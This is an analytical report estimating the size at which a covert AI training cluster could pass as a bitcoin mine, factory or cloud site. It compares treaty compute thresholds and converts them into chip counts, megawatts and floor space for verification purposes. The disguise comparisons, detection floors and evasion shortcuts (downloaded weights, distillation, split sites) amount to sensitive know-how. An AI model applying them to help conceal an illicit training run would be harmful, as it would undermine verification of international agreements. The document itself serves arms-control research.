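# How small a covert AI training cluster must be before a cover story is plausible

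## What a covert training run and its cover story are

A covert training run is the training of an AI model in breach of an international agreement, hidden from the other parties. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so the operators must either try to hide the site or explain it. A cover story is a false but ordinary explanation, such as that the site is a bitcoin mine. Whether it is believable depends largely on the size of the cluster, the set of chips networked to work on one run. A hundred chips fit into a shipping container, while a hundred thousand need as much power as a small city. The story stops being believable somewhere between those sizes, and published figures allow a rough estimate of where.

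### The agreements such a run would break

As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting AI training is in force, and the United States and China, whose consent would matter most, are not publicly negotiating one. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The agreement commits them to talks but not to any limits. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That understanding does not cover training, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear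 in any written statement from the talks. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Proposals for domestic law go further. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set out principles for American legislation at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model. The article also mentions a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligent AI outright. None of this is law, and Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

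The question is still practical, because researchers have already drafted agreements with numerical limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit on computing. A government deciding whether to sign would want to know how large a violation it could miss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot check on their rivals. A limit far below what anyone can detect would mostly restrain honest states.

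Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centers as long as no agreement forbids them. Once one does, they expect violators to train covertly, perhaps by spreading the work over many smaller sites. They think the violators would likely be well-resourced states.

### What training takes

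A large language model is a mathematical function with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, works out which way to move each number to shrink the error, and moves them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition.

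One such arithmetic operation is a FLOP, or floating-point operation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. The company xAI used about fifty times as much to train its model Grok 4, according to figures in *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing used for AI. Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the same training.

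Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the number format usual for training. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which Epoch AI rates at about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each. That cluster equals about 7,500 H100-equivalents. Training Grok 4 took about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

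The size of a run, the number of chips and the time are tied together by one line of arithmetic:

*total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running*

The third factor accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data, much of it from other chips. If H100s achieve a third of their rated speed, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about five weeks on 10,000 of them, most of a year on 1,000, and nine and a half years on 100. Anyone who wants the model soon needs thousands of chips, which is why Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for several months.

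The chips also have to sit close together because they constantly exchange results during training, so builders stack them in cabinets called racks. These racks are the first physical trace of a training run. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI compares this to the consumption of 100 American homes. By that comparison, a megawatt would supply a thousand homes.

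Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about one kilowatt per chip. All-in power, the electricity for chips, servers, network and cooling together, matters for a covert site because the grid connection has to supply it. Nearly all of this power becomes heat. At these densities, fans and ordinary air conditioning cannot remove the heat, so liquid carries it out of the racks and large chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors. Epoch AI notes that this equipment has to stand outside, where satellites can photograph it.

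Construction workers and chip purchases could also expose a covert cluster. OpenAI's data center at Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and its builders planned on about two years of construction. A covert cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have about 1/200 of Abilene's planned computing capacity, so it would need far fewer builders, and fewer people could reveal it. Its operator would still have to buy chips from a small number of makers.

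Wasil and colleagues match these traces to five kinds of evidence that a government can gather without the suspect's permission: satellite and infrared images, electricity data, customs records, financial records and insider reports. Epoch AI already locates large data centers from outside, starting with news, company announcements and satellite images, then reading permits and company disclosures. Its success shows that open sources can reveal data centers whose owners file honest paperwork, but it is much weaker evidence that they can reveal those whose owners file false paperwork.

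### Hiding a site and disguising it

An agreement of this kind would have each party declare its facilities and the chips in them. A party can cheat by lying about what the chips at a declared site are doing, or by using undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues divide verification the same way, into checking the declared uses of computing and establishing that no undeclared uses exist.

Nuclear arms control has long experience with both monitoring declared sites and looking for undeclared ones, and the undeclared sites gave it more trouble. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that the early international inspection system focused on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and Baker finds no known major failure since,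 though a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. He also notes that every program the inspectors missed was either discovered by outsiders or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

An undeclared AI site can escape detection by being hidden or disguised. The operators of a hidden site try to keep anyone from seeing it, and Wasil and colleagues give underground construction as an example. A disguised site stands in plain view, with a permit and a grid connection, but its owner gives a false explanation for it. Koopmanschap and Barten class both as active concealment, which they describe as under-investigated.

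Verifiers can find a hidden cluster more easily with more satellites, better sensors and more informants. These help less against a disguised cluster, because the building may have been in the image archive for years, and its electricity account on the utility's books, both under the wrong label. Another photograph of the roof adds little, and verifiers need a test that distinguishes the building from legitimate ones like it. A disguise spares the operators the expense of tunnels and concealed cooling, but they must keep their story consistent across permits, utility bills, equipment orders, staff and customers, any of which may give it away.

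Three disguises come up most readily, because the honest versions also draw a lot of power around the clock:

- **A bitcoin mine** is a hall full of specialised computers that earn cryptocurrency by repeating a simple calculation. It uses power steadily and throws off heat much as an AI cluster does, but the machines inside are different, and an expert who walked in would know.
- **An industrial site**, such as a large refrigeration plant or a factory whose process never stops, can account for the electricity and perhaps for the cooling. It has to have some industry in it, or at least look as though it does.
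- **A commercial cloud** rents computing to customers and may own exactly the same AI chips that a covert run needs. The sign on the door is accurate. The lie concerns who is using the chips and what for.

An inspector can expose a false mine or factory by visiting it. At a cloud data center, the inspector would find exactly what the owner said was there, and would have to learn something about the work running on the chips to detect a covert training run. A cloud data center can even be a declared site, in which case the verifier already knows where the chips are.

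### Why size decides

A cover story works when many honest sites look like the covert one and no easy test tells them apart. The ordinary sites that resemble a covert cluster in size and power use are its reference class, which grows as the cluster shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Those figures include only data centers. Commercial electricity customers of all kinds with loads around a tenth of a megawatt number in the millions.

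A cluster also becomes less conspicuous from outside as it gets smaller. A 10-megawatt cluster needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A 1-megawatt cluster can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt cluster fits entirely inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

A small calculation shows how the two conditions work on each other. Suppose one covert cluster sits among *N* honest sites, and a remote test, say an analysis of satellite images, raises an alarm at the covert site with probability *d* and at each honest site with probability *f*. The test will produce about *fN* false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm is the real one is roughly

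*d / (d + fN)*

A fairly good test might have *d* at 90% and *f* at 5% (both invented for illustration). With 20 look-alikes, nearly half of all alarms are genuine, and a couple of visits are enough to check them. With 1,000 look-alikes, there are about 50 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine. With 20,000, there are about a thousand false alarms. For comparison, Wasil and colleagues note that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons provided for 18 on-site inspections a year.

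The formula also shows that a large reference class does not by itself make a cover story safe. If an easy follow-up test cut *f* from 5% to 0.1%, a reference class of 1,000 would yield only one false alarm. A large category with an easy test can therefore protect a covert cluster less well than a smaller category without one. Bitcoin mining might be such a large category if inspectors are allowed inside. All of this assumes that a covert cluster exists. If none does, every alarm is false, and inspectors who keep investigating honest firms will soon lose the political support they need.

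Shrinking the cluster makes a run take longer, which gives operators a reason not to shrink it indefinitely. At a hundred chips, the run in the earlier example takes most of a decade. Operators could recover some of that time by splitting the run between sites joined by ordinary network links, which is called decentralized training. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. A verifier who has shown that no single large site exists has therefore not quite ruled out a large run.

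### The steps of the estimate

The estimate starts with the total FLOP of the smallest training run the parties would care about, because a verifier does not need to find clusters too small to do anything the agreement forbids. That total, the deadline and the speed of the chips determine the number of H100-equivalents needed, which is then used to estimate the all-in power and floor space.

The next step is to look for honest sites in the same range, treating mines and industrial plants separately from commercial clouds because inspectors can establish much less from a site visit to a cloud. The step after that is to find each method's detection floor, the size below which it can no longer distinguish a covert cluster from ordinary sites. Koopmanschap and Barten place the floor for satellite images near 10 megawatts. The cover story is plausible if the cluster the run requires is smaller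 than the floors of the available methods and its reference class of honest sites is large.

That answer will change over time. Hardware efficiency, the computing done per unit of electricity, improves with each generation of chips. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, so a given capability takes less computing every year. Both trends reduce the size of the cluster required, which makes it easier to disguise. With these trends included, the estimate can extend to frontier-scale clusters, here 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, and to the registration threshold, the size above which an agreement should require a site to be declared and monitored.

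An error in an early step of the estimate carries through to the end. If a dangerous training run takes a tenth of the compute the analyst assumed, it also needs a tenth of the chips and power, and the cluster may be one of many thousands of data centers of similar size instead of one of several hundred. Published proposals also disagree most about this compute threshold, measured in FLOP. The strictest would prohibit runs a thousand times smaller than the most permissive would.

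## Deciding how much computing counts as a dangerous run

An analyst can adopt a limit from one of the several laws and draft agreements that name a total of training FLOP above which duties or bans begin. An analyst can also start from a capability that the parties fear, such as helping a novice to build a biological weapon, and use the size of the smallest training run that has produced it. Neither method gives a definitive figure, because the people who draft the limits admit to guessing, and capabilities do not correspond neatly to the size of the run.

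### Limits in laws and proposals

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A developer who can show that the model poses no such risk despite its size is exempt from these duties.

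California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, summarises the law as requiring developers to be open about their models, report incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Executive Order 14110, a federal measure that ceased to apply in January 2025, used the same threshold for reports to the US government, and 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

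Neither of the two surviving laws forbids a training run of any size, though some proposals do. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the training code and data in advance and wait for on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run in writing.

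Scher and colleagues add a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights, or adjustable numbers, of many of these models, so anyone can download them. No agreement can recall those copies, so the post-training limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

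At the permissive end, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example in which the ban begins at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and developers register runs above 10<sup>25</sup>. Koopmanschap and Barten list the same two figures for *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Miotti's earlier limits were much lower. His *Taking control* (2023) put the ban at 10<sup>24</sup>, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey of such schemes, cites a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil with a cap of 10<sup>21</sup>, a millionth of the ban threshold in *A Narrow Path*.

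Koopmanschap and Barten record *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) as proposing a ban at 10<sup>25</sup>. But the paper gives that number only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, and leaves the actual limit to an expert panel that would meet regularly to revise it.

| Rule | Training FLOP | Status | What crossing the line triggers |
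|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Law | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Law | Transparency and incident reports, with fines for violations |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup>; 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training | Proposal | Ban; prior approval needed from 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | Proposal | Ban in Koopmanschap and Barten's list; scrutiny in the paper |
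| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | Proposal | Ban; licence needed from 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | Proposal | Ban; registration from 10<sup>25</sup> |

Arms control offers some support for defining a dangerous run by a number alone. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that a number prevents disputes over what a vaguer rule means. They also call their own numbers best guesses. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change could last up to thirty days before the United States and China had to agree to it. A verifier therefore has to plan for the threshold to change.

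### What models of these sizes could do

Developers of the leading closed models rarely say how much computing they used, so the figures for those models are outside estimates, mostly by Epoch AI. DeepSeek and Meta have reported their own figures.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Basis | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Developer's report | Yes |
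| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Estimate | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Estimate | Yes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Estimate | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Developer's report | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Estimate | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Estimate | No |

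The amount of computing used to train the models on this list is a poor guide to their ability. GPT-4 was the strongest model available when OpenAI released it. Less than two years later, DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the computing, and Scher and colleagues still place V3 near the state of the art in August 2025. A threshold set at GPT-4's level of computing in 2023 would have missed V3, a better model. Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much computing as GPT-5, which came out a month later and did at least as well on most public tests.

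OpenAI's safety assessments from August 2025 come closest to locating a danger point. Before releasing gpt-oss-120B as a free download, the company fine-tuned a copy to be as harmful as it could in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this copy fell short of the level it calls "High", at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Two days later it released GPT-5 and, as a precaution, treated the reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry. Taken at face value, this puts the danger point in mid-2025 between 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The upper figure is more than ten times the lower, OpenAI was judging its own products, and it said that it had no definitive evidence for GPT-5's rating.

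Heim and Koessler had arrived at a similar range a year earlier by looser reasoning. They thought that models between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, then the most advanced, might already show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities, and they called it very cautious to regulate models between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>. Such judgements quickly become outdated as algorithms become more efficient. Even for their lowest threshold, 10<sup>22</sup>, Scher and colleagues say only that models of that size have so far appeared innocuous.

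### Why no figure marks the danger point

Every number in the table above is the amount of computing that went into a model. A covert project may need to do only a small part of that computing itself, and the part it does in secret determines the size of its cluster.

After pre-training, the long text-prediction stage, developers train a model further to follow instructions, reason at length or handle a particular kind of work. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that this post-training usually used about 1% as much computing as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The resulting gain in ability could match that from 5 to 20 times as much pre-training. Developers have since put far more computing into post-training, so the 1% figure no longer describes the leading models. It is still a fair indication of how little computing a project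 needs to change a model that someone else has pre-trained.

DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further until it could work through long chains of reasoning. Going by the rounded figures above, the extra training took less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and R1 was much stronger than V3 in mathematics and programming. A covert project that downloaded V3 today could attempt something similar, and it would not appear in any count of large training runs. It could not expect the full multiplier of 5 to 20, because the published V3 already includes some of those gains.

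The 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP limit on post-training is meant to close this gap, but it is hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week, so the same chips would reach 10<sup>23</sup> in about ten weeks. No search for suspicious buildings will find sixteen chips, so an agreement that limits runs this small has to rely on tracking the chips themselves.

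Distillation is another shortcut. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model gains much of its ability with far less computing than it took to train the larger one. Aguirre would add the computing used to train the larger model to the smaller model's total. That sum is a sensible measure of how dangerous the small model might be, but a verifier can learn little from it about the hidden site, since the larger model may belong to a company on another continent.

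The largest openly published model roughly limits how much training computation a covert project can avoid doing itself. Rahman identifies this model as Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A project that wants to go well beyond published models still has to do most of the computation itself, and a limit on large runs is most effective against such a project.

Trial runs also raise the requirement. Before a final run, developers carry out many smaller ones to choose a design and find mistakes. Aguirre would leave discarded trials out of a model's total, but a covert project still needs chip time for them. A team copying a published recipe needs fewer trials than one trying to get ahead of everyone else, which probably needs a great many.

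Running a trained model also takes computing. A hundred thousand copies of a capable AI looking for software flaws around the clock could do a lot of harm, even if one copy might do little. Aguirre's example therefore also limits the speed at which anyone may run a model, to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. The chips that trained a model can run it afterwards, so an operator who does one after the other needs more time but not a larger building.

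The rules differ on which computing to count. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to re-measure it each time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes the same dispute over whether to count computing used for post-training and for running the model. For example, a project that adds 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to a downloaded copy of V3 has a cumulative total of 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is well under the European threshold, but it has already reached the post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

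### FLOP as a stand-in for danger

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using FLOP anyway. A developer can calculate the total before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. A FLOP limit is also harder to evade than a limit on test scores, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test, while using less computing with the same methods produces a weaker model. Cost rises with FLOP too, so a FLOP limit leaves out small firms. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which Heim and Koessler call optimistic, they estimate that a final run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cost about $7 million and one of 10<sup>26</sup> about $70 million.

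Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss any danger the testers have not thought of. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, and once it exists it may be too late.

The first objection to judging a run's danger by its computing is that computing is only indirectly linked to harm. More computing lowers the model's average error in predicting text, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is loose. A few abilities get worse as models grow, others seem to appear suddenly, and the harm done depends on who is using the model and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Specialised biological models don't fit the pattern at all, since they generally need about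 a hundredth of the computing of general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler call FLOP a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as an "initial filter" to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Heim and Koessler's filter needs a second stage in which someone tests the model, but a government that suspects a hidden cluster cannot test a model it has never seen. They also hold that the harsher the consequence of crossing a threshold, the higher the threshold should be. Scher and colleagues do the reverse, placing a ban at a tenth of the size at which European law requires notification. They argue that a limit set too high could end in catastrophe, while one set too low would deprive the world of some useful AI. That argument depends on their estimate of the danger, and anyone who thinks superintelligence is remote or likely to be safe will think their limit gives up too much.

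The European figure would be a poor choice for a treaty for a different reason. The AI Act aims at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Heim and Koessler read its threshold as one that should rise as those models advance. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would cross such a threshold by the end of 2028, which gives regulators another reason to raise it. A treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would have to lower its figure as methods improve.

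Despite these objections, a threshold in FLOP is useful for estimating the size of a covert cluster because, unlike a threshold such as "able to help a novice build a weapon," it can be converted into an estimate of the chips and electricity needed.

### The four sizes carried forward

No single computing threshold is defensible, so the estimate uses four, each ten times the last. The prices are extrapolated from Heim and Koessler's rental figure and cover only the final training run.

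- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about $700,000, is the strict case. It is the point at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and it lies just below the strongest open models of 2025. A verifier who has to catch runs of this size is insisting on a wide margin of safety.
- 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about $7 million, is the European line and about half of GPT-4. It also falls inside the bracket that OpenAI's assessments imply for mid-2025, which makes it the most reasonable single guess at where a run built from scratch with the methods of that year began to matter.
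- 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about $70 million, is California's line and roughly one and a half times GPT-5. It stands for a violator who wants to keep up with the leading companies of 2025.
- 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about $700 million, is where Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would begin their bans. It is twice the estimate for Grok 4, and stands for an attempt to overtake everyone else in secret.

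## Converting computing into chips, power and floor space

Three short formulas turn a total of training FLOP into a building:

*number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (speed of each chip × utilization × seconds of running)*

*all-in power = number of chips × all-in watts per chip*

*building area = all-in power × square metres per kilowatt*

The analyst picks the total FLOP and the running time, and the other terms describe equipment. Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves over the whole run, and square metres per kilowatt measures how tightly builders pack the equipment.

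The main worked example is a 90-day training run on H100s. This is an ordinary pace for a serious developer, since Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have taken about 78 days to train with every chip in use.

### How much work a chip gets done

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Training programs commonly use 16 or 8 bits per number, and the chip multiplies about twice as fast with 8 bits. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit one. The figure usually quoted for an H100, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, is the 16-bit speed, rounded.

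No training run reaches the peak, and few companies publish enough to show how close they come. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. The company's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s. The model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, covers the whole model family and lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B version. The rest is division:

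- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.11 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds
- 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP ÷ 1.11 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for each chip
- 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ÷ 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 35% of the 16-bit peak

Meta's engineers report a higher figure, 38% to 43%, but it measures speed only while the program is running. The chip-hours probably also include time lost to crashes and restarts. The lower figure is better for sizing a cluster because a covert operator would lose time too. It could still be slightly off, since Meta does not itemize the hours and some may have gone to work outside the main run.

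Utilization also depends on cluster size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. The 35% figure is therefore a guess for several hundred thousand chips, and probably too high. It may also be too high for small clusters if the team is less skilled than Meta's, which reached its figures after careful tuning.

Cost estimates depend heavily on the throughput assumed per chip. Heim and Koessler's rental estimate of $7 million for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP implies about 700 trillion FLOP/s per chip, twice what Meta achieved. At Meta's rate, the run would cost about $14 million.

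Chip speeds on data sheets are easy to misread. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a German university computing service, lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit ones. Both are marked "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speeds halve, so 1,979 trillion is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it. An analyst who assumed that chips ran at 35% of the highest listed speed would conclude that a 90-day run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs about 930 chips. The right answer on Meta's figures is about 3,700.

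The common unit, the H100-equivalent, has the same problem. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines it by the chip's 8-bit speed without sparsity, because Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. Against that speed, Meta's utilization was 17%. Either percentage gives the right number of chips if the analyst pairs it with the speed it was measured against.

### From chips to megawatts

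An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. To estimate all-in power, Epoch AI starts with the power of the AI servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives what the industry calls IT power. It then multiplies by 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, or 1.4 for everyone else, to cover cooling and electrical losses.

For servers without a detailed data sheet, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to estimate IT power. For the H100, that gives about 1.2 kilowatts per chip before cooling and 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts with cooling included.

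Two papers on verification give rougher figures. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, which is so close to Epoch AI's figure for IT power that it probably leaves out cooling. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, with servers and switches included.

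A reasonable estimate is 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100, or 1.7 at a site with inefficient cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of one kilowatt is too low for the H100 but about right for newer chips.

The most common mistake in estimating power is leaving out cooling, partly because public databases often list IT power, which excludes it. Epoch AI counts 15.1 gigawatts of IT power across the 96 AI data centers it tracks, but 19.6 gigawatts of total facility power. Someone who compared the IT figure with grid connections, which supply the whole facility, would be off by about 30%.

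These sites typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because chips sit idle or wait for maintenance. A cluster with a 5-megawatt connection might therefore average only 3 to 4 megawatts on its electricity bill. A cluster used only for one long training run would be near the top of that range.

### From megawatts to floor space

Koopmanschap and Barten fit a 10-megawatt facility into roughly 2,000 square metres, or 0.2 square metres per kilowatt. Their smallest case is 100 H100-equivalents in a 12-metre container. The container covers some 29 square metres and the chips draw about 100 kilowatts, so this case takes up about 0.3 square metres per kilowatt.

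Very large sites have nearly the same ratio of floor space to power. One of the eight buildings planned for OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, covers about 45,000 square metres (484,960 square feet), according to a blueprint that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI's best estimate of its power is 147 megawatts, which gives 0.31 square metres per kilowatt. The main building of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, covers about 73,000 square metres. At around 300 megawatts, the usual figure for the site, that is 0.24 square metres per kilowatt.

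The ratio holds from a container up to a building the size of ten football pitches, and racks explain part of it. In Meta's cluster, each rack held 16 H100s, so 3,700 chips would fill about 230 racks. If each rack takes 3 square metres, including its share of the aisles, the racks need about 700 square metres. In a building of 1,000 square metres, that leaves about 300 for electrical rooms and pumps. Racks of newer chips are denser, so a modern hall could be smaller, though the equipment that powers and cools it shrinks less.

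The land around the buildings follows no such rule. The Abilene campus covers 3.5 square kilometres, about ten times the area of its main buildings. Epoch AI considers the campus a better measure of a data center's physical footprint because it includes the energy and cooling equipment, which makes sense for a site built on cleared farmland. But the chips in a 5-megawatt cluster might occupy a corner of an existing warehouse, and a verifier who applied the campus ratio of about 3 square metres per kilowatt would be looking for a plot of 15,000 square metres.

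### The four sizes

The table below uses 35% utilization in the 16-bit format, 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and 0.2 to 0.3 square metres per kilowatt.

| Training FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | All-in power | Building area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 370 | 0.5 MW | 100–150 m² |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,700 | 5 MW | 1,000–1,500 m² |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 37,000 | 50 MW | 10,000–15,000 m² |
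| 10<sup>27</sup> | 370,000 | 500 MW | 100,000–150,000 m² |

At the strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a violator needs two dozen of Meta's racks and the floor space of a large apartment. On the same schedule, a run at the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP draws 5 megawatts, half the 10 megawatts below which satellite images become unreliable. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP takes more than three Abilene buildings.

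Newer chips would reduce the power needed for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP only from 5 megawatts to 4. Three of the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2, Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta, together hold about 2.9 million H100-equivalents on 2.4 gigawatts of IT power, or 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's average overhead for cooling raises that to about 1.1 kilowatts. The choice of chip also matters. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, uses about 50% more power per H100-equivalent than those three sites.

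Switching to 8-bit numbers saves more. If a violator reached 35% of the 8-bit peak, the run would take half as many chips, and with current hardware the four rows would fall to about 0.2, 2, 20 and 200 megawatts. The H100 also supports the 8-bit format, so operators with older chips could get much of this saving. The 35% figure is optimistic, though, because the chips' memory and network connections do not speed up with the arithmetic, and the chips would probably spend more of their time waiting. Training with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days therefore probably takes between 2 and 5 megawatts, and 10<sup>26</sup> between 20 and 50.

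### Comparing the figures with a real site

At first glance, Google's data center in Omaha supports the power range used for H100s. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives it 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power. That is 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 1.4 with the cooling allowance for a large cloud company.

The agreement is partly luck, because Omaha contains no H100s, only several generations of Google's own chips. Judging by the dated entries in Epoch AI's record, the first building needs about 2 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent and the third about 0.7, and the average happens to match the H100's figure.

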